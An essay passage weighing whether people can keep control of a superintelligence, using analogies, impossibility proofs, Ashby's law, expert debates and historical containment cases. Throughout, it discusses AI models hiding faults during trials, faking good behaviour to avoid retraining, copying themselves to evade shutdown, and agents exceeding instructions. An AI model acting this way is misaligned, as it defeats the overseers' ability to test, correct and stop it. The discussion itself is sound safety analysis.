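By August 2025 he was proposing the exception as a model for AI. According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he told an industry conference that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead build it to care for them as a mother does. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". In December he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months.

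A baby has little control. It can get someone to feed it and pick it up, but it can't refuse a vaccination or choose another mother. By Chin and colleagues' definition, it reliably achieves a few goals and has no say over the rest. An AI that cared for us like a mother would likewise follow its own judgement. That might be a good future, but people would have given up control to be looked after.

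The mechanism may not carry over to AI either. Evolution took many millions of years to produce maternal care, infants died when it failed, and some mothers still neglect their children. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, in *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, thinks the idea may not be terrible, but that nobody is close to being able to give an AI precisely this instinct. Developers can run trials much faster than evolution did, but they can recover from a failed trial only if the system is too weak to do irreversible harm.

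### Who controls the experts

Hinton's claim also drew letters to the Guardian from Withers and Burt (2025), published as *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*. Burt discussed slavery and political oppression. Enslavers were no more intelligent than the people they enslaved, but they had guns, courts and one another's help. So control does not require superior intelligence, although this example doesn't show that anyone can control others who are much more intelligent.

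Parasites are closer to a real exception. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, yet it can make a carpenter ant leave its nest, climb a plant and clamp its jaws on a leaf. The ant dies there, and the fungus grows out of its head and drops spores on the ground below. The fungus changes the ant's behavior with chemicals that act on its body, and evolution has had a long time to refine them. A fossil leaf with similar bite marks is about 48 million years old.

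But the fungus can produce only this one sequence of behaviour. AI developers share part of the fungus's advantage, since they can change a model's weights directly, which no employer can do to an employee's brain. Developers might use this access to train in a narrow reflex, such as stopping on command. However, they mostly don't know which weights do what, and a model that could plan might find a way around the reflex.

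Company directors often know much less chemistry or computing than the staff they oversee. But they can legally dismiss staff, who have a reason to avoid dismissal because they are paid. Directors can also hire one expert to check another's work. Dismissal carries over fairly well to AI, because an operator can shut a model down or cancel its passwords, unless it has found a way to keep running elsewhere. Pay, like fines, works only if the system's goals require something its operators can withhold. A second AI can check the first, but two copies of one model may miss the same problems or conceal each other's.

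A patient under anaesthetic depends completely on someone who knows far more. Surgeons need the patient's consent and a licence, courts can punish them, and most surgeons want the patient to recover. The other safeguards can be slow to stop a surgeon who lacks that motive. The English surgeon Ian Paterson performed needless breast operations for years on patients who had no way of knowing they were needless. Colleagues raised concerns in 2003, but his hospital did not suspend him until 2011, and he went to prison in 2017.

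I don't think directors and patients are true exceptions to Hinton's rule. Judges, inspectors and other surgeons protect the patient, and together they know at least as much as the surgeon does. A superintelligence would have no human peers to inspect it. Other AI systems might be able to inspect it, but then people would have to control those systems.

### What ants could ask of humans

Patients can at least say what a good result would be. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that we could tell a superintelligence that much, even if it wanted to obey us. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs from the humans' point of view. He asks what the ants' success would look like, not how they achieved it.

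In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because their work never included science. The humans in the second memoir have more freedom but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the colonies.

The ants could prevent this by restricting the humans, but many ants die in the third, fourth and fifth memoirs, where they do so. In the third, humans may study disease in their spare time but can only do the same jobs as before. In the fourth, they may only give the ants information, and they can't explain an infection to an ant. In the fifth, they may only do things an ant would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug.

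The sixth group of humans is not allowed to alter an anthill, but it fills other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, even though the ants might have liked to live on those planets too. In the seventh memoir, a council tries to decide what ants would want if they understood physics, and its members disagree.

Conitzer concludes that many of today's alignment methods suit more modest systems, such as an AI that is faster than humans or better than them in a few fields. He suggests that aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. He does not think the task is hopeless. He borrows the term from computer science, where people often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve efficiently.

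The argument depends on the size of the gap in intelligence. Unlike ants, people can make general requests, such as "cure this disease and warn us about side effects", and can judge a drug by whether patients recover, without knowing how it works. Conitzer replies that we can't rule out that something important lies beyond human understanding, and gives quantum physics as a possible hint that something does. But an AI could understand physics far better than we do and still be able to explain most of the choices it wanted us to make.

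If people had to err in one direction, they would do better to restrict a superintelligence too much than too little. In the analogy, humans stand in for the superintelligence and ants for people. Ants living beside anteater farms would be better off without humans, whereas ants whose human advisers can't cure them are no worse off than they would be without humans.

### Counting disturbances and responses

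Some people have looked for a general law that would settle the question. Chin and colleagues based their third requirement for control on the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956.

Suppose a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at a constant temperature and has a cooler with three settings. Without the cooler, six kinds of weather would leave the greenhouse between 0 and 5 degrees too warm. The table gives the resulting temperature in degrees above the target.

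| Cooler setting | +0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Remove 1° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Remove 2° | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

By choosing the right setting each day, the gardener can reduce the six temperatures to two, 0 and 3, but never to one. No setting gives the same temperature in two kinds of weather, so each temperature can come from at most three kinds, one per setting. In general, with $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses,

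$$\text{number of different outcomes} \geq \frac{D}{R}.$$

A gardener who wants to keep a greenhouse at one temperature needs at least as many settings as there are kinds of weather. Similarly, if a superintelligence could cause more kinds of trouble than people had ways to respond, people could not prevent all of it.

But the inequality holds only if no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. If all the extra heat came from sunlight, a shutter that kept the sun out would deal with all six kinds of weather. An off switch works the same way, as long as the AI can't disable it. $D$ also counts only what the opponent can do, no matter how much it can think of. A chess program that beats every human can only output moves, so nobody needs superhuman skill to control it. Ashby's law is therefore a reason to limit what an AI system can do, but it doesn't show that a less intelligent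 controller must fail.

### What the impossibility proofs show

Other attempts at proof come from the theory of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen used a similar argument about computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs.

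Cohen's version starts by assuming that a perfect virus detector exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code. If the detector reports a virus, the program does nothing. If the detector reports that the program is clean, the program copies itself into other programs. The detector is wrong either way, so there can be no perfect detector.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply Turing's result to harm:

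1. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ stops, does something harmful.
3. Running $T$ is harmless in itself, so the new program harms people if and only if $T$ stops.
4. Harm could therefore tell us whether $T$ stops, for any $T$ and $I$. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

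"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" defines a machine as containable if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The paper concludes that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence, assuming it could run any program with the state of the world as the program's input.

The Max Planck Society announced the result in a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The theorem is much narrower than that title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, no method can check every possible program, but engineers can check a particular one, and they can write it so that it is easier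 to check. In 2009, for example, a team in Australia proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires.

A checker that is allowed to reject some safe programs can also be right every time it approves one. For example, it could approve only programs that have no means of changing other programs. It would reject Cohen's program, which would then do nothing, so the checker would have rejected a harmless program, but no virus would have spread.

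CSER also replied that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, which looks like a weaker reply now that AI agents routinely write and run new code. But a laptop can run arbitrary programs too, and its owner can still disconnect it or decide which files a program may open. An operator can contain an AI without predicting its behavior by never letting it act on the world, though Alfonseca and colleagues note that this would mean giving up the AI's benefits.

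They also accept that approximate methods could make the error rate very small, though never zero. They doubt that formal checks could work on a machine whose input is the whole state of the world. They may be right, but for practical reasons that would remain even if the halting problem had a solution. Nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a precise condition, or how to work out from a large model's weights everything it might do.

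### Perpetual motion and perpetual safety

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said people would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, then keep it free of bugs for a century or more. He grants that people can keep up for a while, but thinks the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too large and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the chances of success are "close to zero".

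Perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved. The comparison needs some similar law for safety, and the undecidability proofs don't supply one because they allow people to check particular systems. What remains is the worry that even small risks add up over time. If the chance of losing control in year $t$ is $p_t$, the chance of never losing it is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

As with nuclear war, a constant yearly risk of losing control of AI makes disaster almost certain eventually. But people could keep control forever without the risk ever reaching zero, if it falls fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at one percent a year and halves every ten years, the chance of never losing control is about 86 percent.

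Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise because AI systems will keep learning and rewriting themselves. In a passage quoted in *Designing for perpetual control*, he says people would need a guarantee that each new version is as safe as the last. This is a serious problem if a system changes itself without anyone's approval, but less so if people can test each version and go back to an earlier one.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the arguments of Fridman's guests, and compares Yampolskiy's with those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to appear along the way, such as personal AI assistants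 that block manipulative messages as a spam filter would.

Fridman objected that getting a model to do something unintended is very different from killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that today's failures are small only because today's systems can't do much damage. The reply is fair, but it also suggests that people could keep failures small by limiting what a system can do.

### Intelligence, knowledge and power

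Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argues for limiting powers in this way. He thinks an AI system's effect on the world depends less on its intelligence ($I$) than on its knowledge ($K$) and its control ($C$), by which he means the actions it is able and permitted to take. He scores each from 0 to 1 and writes

$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C.$$

A system with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is. With $K = 0.5$, a system with high intelligence and little control ($I = 1$, $C = 0.1$) has a competence of only 0.2, while one with no intelligence and a lot of control ($I = 0$, $C = 0.9$) has a competence of 1.35. Luuk offers the formula as a simple scheme and did not derive it from measurements, so these numbers only illustrate his view. His best evidence is that rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm.

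Luuk also simulated agents that search for useful discoveries among many useless ideas. If a fraction $r$ of the ideas are useful, an agent with intelligence $\beta$ picks a useful one with probability $\beta + (1-\beta)r$. An agent with $\beta = 0.9$ is then at most nine times as fast as one with $\beta = 0.1$, however rare useful ideas are. When he added compulsory approvals to the simulation of a purely digital setting, the average advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, because every agent has to wait for them. If one agent needs 10 days and another 90, for example, a 30-day wait raises their times to 40 and 120 days, which reduces a ninefold advantage to threefold.

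The simulation's agents only choose from a list of ideas. They can't invent a faster test or trick someone into skipping an approval, which are the kinds of abilities people fear most in a superintelligence. Luuk accepts that restricting a superintelligence's powers would be futile, leaving only alignment, if every complex system had a flaw that gave access to critical machinery and the superintelligence was sure to find it. But he argues that whether an AI can find such a flaw, and use it before defenders respond, depends on how people have built that system. He considers purely digital settings the most dangerous, because an AI can try things quickly there, and recommends physical keys and approval by several people for critical actions.

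Luuk's account fits the human cases better than Hinton's rule does. Directors can oversee chemists they don't understand because they keep the power to dismiss them. The gorilla comparison is still a warning that a much more intelligent opponent might gain powers nobody meant it to have, and some AI agents exceeded their instructions in 2026. People may also hand those powers over, as Luuk notes that companies have commercial reasons to give AI agents wide access and to drop approvals that slow them down.

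## AI as an ordinary technology, and the case against analogies

Luuk hopes to keep AI safe by limiting what it is able and permitted to do. Engineers already limit aircraft, medical devices and trading programs this way, and some people expect similar methods to be enough for AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society profoundly, but see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

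Their view also rests on a comparison, and that comparison has to pass the same test as the others. Other critics would rather keep all comparisons out of the argument.

### Slow adoption and many kinds of control

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the claim that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that people take up new technologies slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned the whole building around production lines and trained their workers differently.

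Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread of AI to take decades as well. They cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. These figures don't show how fast people are adopting AI now.

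Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this case to explain why hospitals are cautious about complex models. But caution did not stop hundreds of hospitals from installing the tool before outside researchers published its results in 2021.

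Much of the essay is about how to control AI systems once they are in use. A company could trust the model completely or have a person approve everything it does, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in the many options in between. An operator can give a system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and have a simpler, more reliable program watch it. After automated trading apparently helped cause American share prices to crash suddenly in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

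Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to punish careless companies. Waymo, the most cautious of the large self-driving car companies, became the leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently. Everyone can see whose car has crashed, but researchers still argue about which harms social media causes. So market pressure is likely to discourage carelessness only where people can trace the harm to a product.

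The computer scientist Cal Newport also thinks ordinary precautions would be enough, but he has a much lower opinion of the companies. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames recent scares on "reckless experiments" by laboratories that are racing to build superintelligence. If he is right, good methods of control exist, but some of the companies that most need them aren't using them. That would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that companies will control AI well because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth selling.

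### Catching failures in time

Ordinary technologies usually fail on a small scale before they can fail on a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Suppose a system has a fault that causes harm once in every 10,000 uses. The chance that a trial of $n$ uses misses the fault is

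$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n.$$

The chance that a trial misses the fault is about 90 percent with 1,000 uses, but only about 0.005 percent with 100,000. An operator who expands the system's use in stages will therefore almost certainly find the fault before millions of people depend on it. This works if there is time for the stages and people can recover from the first failure.

Aviation meets both conditions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared making AI safe with making jet engines reliable, which took engineers decades of refinement. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, then put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal split. The crashes left everyone else free to learn from them, and later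 designers knew what to avoid.

LeCun also argues from history that countermeasures follow each technological breakthrough. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument from a podcast interview, he expects attackers and defenders to keep countering each other's advances. In his view, new AI methods spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would keep a decisive lead for long, and many well-behaved AI systems could defend people against a bad one.

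History contains many countermeasures, but some came very late. Smallpox killed people for centuries before anyone had a vaccine. LeCun's argument therefore also depends on AI improving gradually enough for defenders to keep up, and on the damage in the meantime being bearable. Yampolskiy's main reply is that there is no second chance after extinction.

Staged trials would also fail if a system behaved well only because it recognised the trial, since the fault would never appear, however large $n$ was. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem". They argue that developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on outside defences such as bank controls and secure networks. People who fear superintelligence reply that a clever enough system would get past all of these. The earlier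 record of aircraft and power stations can't settle this, because neither can detect an inspection and change its behaviour to pass.

### Whether there will be a point at which to stop

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers a related reason for calm, that people will have several chances to intervene. They could decide not to build a superintelligence, refuse to let it control weapons, stay in charge of the power stations and chip factories it needs, or switch it off.

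Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would have much chance of stopping a superintelligence once it exists. It might hack into weapons, persuade people to supply what it needs, or copy itself before anyone could switch it off. They see more hope in stopping before then, but that requires people to recognise the danger and agree about it. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, and no leading company did. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that companies can't be trusted to act responsibly when the stakes are highest. But one refusal, at a time when the danger seemed remote to many people, is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

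Their case against the later chances depends heavily on what they mean by superintelligence. They count planning and persuasion among the tasks at which it would far exceed people, and anything that fits this description would be hard to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the description makes sense. Like Luuk, they think the important question is how much power a system has, and they would compare AI with people who use AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

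Scott Alexander, who also replied to Chiang about corporations, disputed this prediction. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor's guide quotes, he says that humans evolved on the African savanna with no particular pressure to forecast well, so there is little reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people owe their abilities to tools and training, and that AI is one of the tools. This is a good reply as long as people still add something to what the AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess they hardly do, because a person teamed with a chess program can do little better than play whatever it suggests.

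Alexander's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, also disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The disagreement depends largely on AI that improves AI. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. A hospital's rules, for example, stay the same when a model becomes more capable. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. The following year, estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the feedback from AI improving AI was still too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

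Another dispute is about how to treat a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032 until astronomers measured its path better. Alexander objects to giving such risks a lower priority. The asteroid example seems to support his objection, because astronomers hurried to observe YR4 after seeing the 2 percent figure.

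But Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research. Their objection is to restricting powerful AI to a few organisations in order to contain a superintelligence. If no superintelligence is coming, that policy would leave those organisations with enormous power and make everyone else less able to defend themselves. These are serious harms, and people who favour such restrictions need to show that the danger is large enough to justify them.

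### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people who argue about AI should mostly stop relying on analogies. He accepts them for explaining a new idea or describing how someone feels, but he objects when people choose an analogy for the image it brings to mind and then offer it as evidence. Manheim makes a similar complaint about the pathogen analogy.

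Barnett's main example comes from Cotra's interview with Wiblin, where she compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack you when it grows up. In 2009, for example, a chimpanzee called Travis, raised in a Connecticut home, mauled a friend of his owner. But Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a friendly animal can become dangerous, but to show that AI probably will be dangerous, she would need a reason to think it is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

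Barnett makes the same complaint about evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet people today use contraception. Those who fear AI often infer that a model may also end up with goals that differ from what its training rewarded. Barnett asks why they don't compare training to what one person learns in a lifetime. He also borrows an objection from Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, that people today learn from modern surroundings rather than growing up on the prehistoric savanna and then moving to a city. They are therefore more like a new model trained on new data than an old model in an unfamiliar place.

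He suspects that people apply stricter standards to comparisons they dislike. In his experience, people who worry about AI object much more when he compares it to domesticated animals than when someone compares it to aliens, even though no one has ever observed an alien.

Barnett thinks a fair argument from past cases would collect every relevant case before anyone knew which side the total would support. This is good advice, but we still have to choose what to count. Suppose we want to know how safe it is to live with another species. Dogs kill a few dozen people a year in the United States, where tens of millions of dogs live, so if we count individual animals, it is very safe. Counting species gives a different answer, because the geographer Jared Diamond found that people had domesticated only 14 of the 148 species of large plant-eating mammals that they might have.

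Dogs are mostly gentle because people spent thousands of years breeding from the gentle ones. AI developers also keep models that behave well and retrain those that don't, so the golden retriever is a better comparison than it may first appear. However, a model that could plan might pretend to behave well to avoid being retrained, whereas a wolf cub could not fake gentleness to be chosen for breeding.

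### Whether anyone can do without comparisons

Barnett asked for detailed arguments about real AI systems instead of analogies. One reader pointed out that the systems people are worried about don't exist yet. Barnett had described the future he expected, in which AI systems learn from human culture, fill roles people designed for them, and befriend hundreds of millions of users while regulation grows. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The reader replied that an extrapolation also depends on intuition, and that its reasoning is harder to see than an analogy's.

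The reply is persuasive because someone has to choose which trend to extend. Someone who extends the trend in ability will predict a system that can do far more than today's, while someone who extends the trend in helpfulness will predict a friendly one. Neither trend shows whether a model will stay friendly once it can do far more.

Another critic noticed that Barnett had described AI systems as born into our society, which makes them sound like children. The critic thought a hidden comparison like this was worse than an open one, since readers may mistake it for a technical argument. Barnett replied that he meant the passage to describe what he expected and had made it evocative on purpose. He then added a note to his post saying the passage was not an argument.

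A more practical suggestion was to pair each analogy with a rival, then explain where AI falls between the two. People have bred golden retrievers for their temperament but not chimpanzees, so pairing these animals raises the question of how well training selects for good behaviour. In the interview, Cotra and Wiblin had discussed a rival picture of AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett thought this was unfair, because well-informed optimists don't believe AI is like Google Maps. Pairing therefore works only if the other side would choose the rival analogy themselves.

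Someone else proposed giving analogies little weight and giving more weight to a reference class that both sides accept. A working model of the causes could overrule either. If two people keep responding to each other's reference class with a different one, neither has found a base rate.

This ranking makes the best use of Barnett's criticism while still allowing comparisons. The comparison with viruses is weak evidence that AI will be uncontrollable, but it led to questions about $R$, the average number of new copies each copy makes, and about how much copying happens before anyone notices. Researchers can answer those questions without referring to viruses.

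### How much a comparison sways people

Barnett's worry about images matters because images can influence readers' opinions. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested this with a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Some people read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus, but the crime figures were the same. In one experiment only that word differed. About 71 percent of those who read "beast" suggested tougher enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 54 percent of those who read "virus". The others mostly suggested social reforms, such as reducing poverty. When asked what had influenced them, most people cited the statistics and very few mentioned the metaphor.

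The metaphor made no difference when it came at the end of the report, perhaps because it works by shaping how people understand what they read next. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four similar experiments, published in 2014, and found no overall difference between the beast and virus metaphors. The following year, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that public opinion about crime had shifted, and they found an effect again with updated materials. A single metaphor can probably influence people in some conditions, but may not in others.

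There is less evidence about descriptions of AI. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite Petersen and Almor's finding that whether an AI system is called an agent or an instrument affects how people divide the blame for harm between the system and its creators. Freire and colleagues also describe a study in which people who thought ChatGPT had more knowledge and reasoning ability were more likely to take its advice, but those who thought it was conscious were not. The study doesn't show that these beliefs caused people to take the advice. Both results concern blame and trust, and people could change their minds about either without changing their view of whether AI can be controlled.

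### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues studied how people argue about AI in long interviews, where they have time to explain themselves. They used language models to break down what guests said about the effects of AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. Two models analyzed each passage separately and a third combined their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions with their supporting premises, which the models sorted into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

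Of these conclusions, 209 were about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and classified 82 percent as true conflicts. They then searched for the root disagreements, those that would not disappear if the speakers settled some other point. If people disagreed equally about everything they mentioned, each kind of premise would have about the same share in both columns below.

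| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests talked most about present facts but disagreed much more about causes and forecasts. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Optimists tended to say that nobody has a credible way to build a superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by people rather than evolved.

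These results come from one podcast that mostly covers science and technology. The models also had to infer unstated premises in about three quarters of the arguments. Two people checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but reporting an argument faithfully is easier than deciding exactly where two arguments conflict. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy differed over whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that nobody can recover from. The models labeled this a factual disagreement, but it could just as well be called a disagreement about an analogy.

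The main finding is still believable, partly because a very different study, cited by Koçak and colleagues, had a similar result. That study brought opposing experts together for months. Their views hardly converged, but the study also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causes more than to morals. This helps explain why analogies are so common in the debate. People who disagree about what an unfamiliar system will do, and why, need some basis for their expectations, and a familiar system is an obvious one.

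Severin Field found a similar division in a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Seventy-eight percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as more resources or protection from being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

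Field concluded that people who want to explain AI safety should start with its basic concepts. Some experts may be unworried because they have never encountered the arguments. But others may have skipped the arguments because the conclusion seemed far-fetched, and the survey can't be used to tell the two groups apart. Knowing an idea well also doesn't make it true, just as knowing more astrology than astronomers do doesn't make astrologers right.

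## What separates technologies people controlled from those they did not

Barnett wanted people to gather past cases impartially. The economist James Miller did nearly the opposite in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, describing thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and matching each with historical disasters that followed a similar pattern.

Miller gives ten examples of hired power turning on its employer. The Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors, murdered one who tried to discipline it and later auctioned the throne. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, sent armoured columns towards Moscow in 2023. Miller illustrates the danger of speed with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of leftover code on one server. Its engineers were watching but couldn't work out in time what to switch off.

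Miller's stated aim is to show that fears about superintelligence follow existing patterns, and a list of ten disasters is enough for that. But the list doesn't show how likely such disasters are, because it leaves out powerful outsiders who stayed loyal, such as the Swiss Guard, which has protected popes since 1506. Ten betrayals would be half of all cases if rulers and companies had hired 20 such outsiders, but only one in 200 if they had hired 2,000.

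Some of the harms Miller lists were also corrected later. He is right that markets failed to correct the harm from leaded petrol, but governments did. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

One of Miller's readers asked for examples of societies and living things fighting back, since cancer and parasites haven't stopped life from flourishing. Another checked his story about Soviet factories that met their targets by making a few enormous, useless nails, and traced it to a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine. A worse story from the same discussion was true. An official in Ryazan had nearly all the region's cattle slaughtered to meet a meat target. So people did meet targets in ways that defeated their purpose, but a story that fits this pattern so neatly can circulate for decades before anyone checks it.

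### Nine cases, chosen by a rule

A fairer comparison needs a rule for choosing cases that can include successes as well as failures. Each case below meets three conditions: people made, released or handled the thing; it could do harm far from where it started; and an organised group tried to limit it. None of these conditions depends on whether the attempt succeeded.

| Case | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
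| Smallpox | End the disease | Achieved by 1980 |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Stop making them so that the ozone layer recovers | Production nearly ended, recovery under way |
| Recombinant DNA | Prevent the release of dangerous organisms | No known disaster |
| Editing human embryos | No babies from edited embryos | Three known births |
| Morris worm (1988) | Remove it from the internet | Mostly gone within days |
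| Conficker worm (2008) | Remove it and cut off its authors | Authors mostly cut off, worm never eradicated |
| Nuclear weapons | Limit the number of nuclear states | Nine states |
| Rabbits in Australia | Stop them spreading | Failed |
| Fossil fuels | Prevent dangerous climate change | Emissions over 60% higher than in 1992 |

Dozens of other cases, such as landmines and DDT, would also qualify, so the share of these nine that went well is not a base rate. These nine cases are more useful for comparing features.

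| Case | Copies itself | Inputs scarce and visible | Adapts to controls | Failure noticed early | Can be undone | Who holds it | Loss from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes, human hosts only | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Nobody by choice | Low |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | No | Partly, few factories | No | Yes, by calculation | Over decades | A few dozen makers | Moderate |
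| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps | Partly | No | Untested | Perhaps not | Hundreds of laboratories | Low at first |
| Editing human embryos | By inheritance | No | No | No | Not in the child | Many clinics could | Low but rising |
| Morris worm | Yes | No | No | Within hours | Yes | One author | None |
| Conficker worm | Yes | No | Yes, through its authors | By experts, not owners | One machine at a time | Unknown authors, millions of hosts | None |
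| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Before use | Nine states | High for some |
| Rabbits in Australia | Yes | No | By evolution | No | Only on islands | Nobody by choice | Low |
| Fossil fuels | No | Visible, not scarce | No | Yes | Over centuries | Billions of users | Very high |

None of the seven features alone separates the successes from the failures. People got rid of smallpox and the Morris worm even though both copied themselves, but they have not controlled fossil fuels, which don't. With only nine cases, a combination of features could also easily fit by accident. Comparing cases that are alike in most respects is safer.

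### Two computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The worm reached 6,000 of them, by a common but rough estimate.

Morris seems to have wanted his worm to spread quietly. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but an administrator could have blocked it by faking the answer, so Morris made it install another copy anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until computers slowed to a crawl and administrators noticed within hours. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and distributed fixes, and most of the network recovered within days. In epidemiological terms, Morris's mistake kept $\theta$, the share of spread that happens before anyone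 can notice, low.

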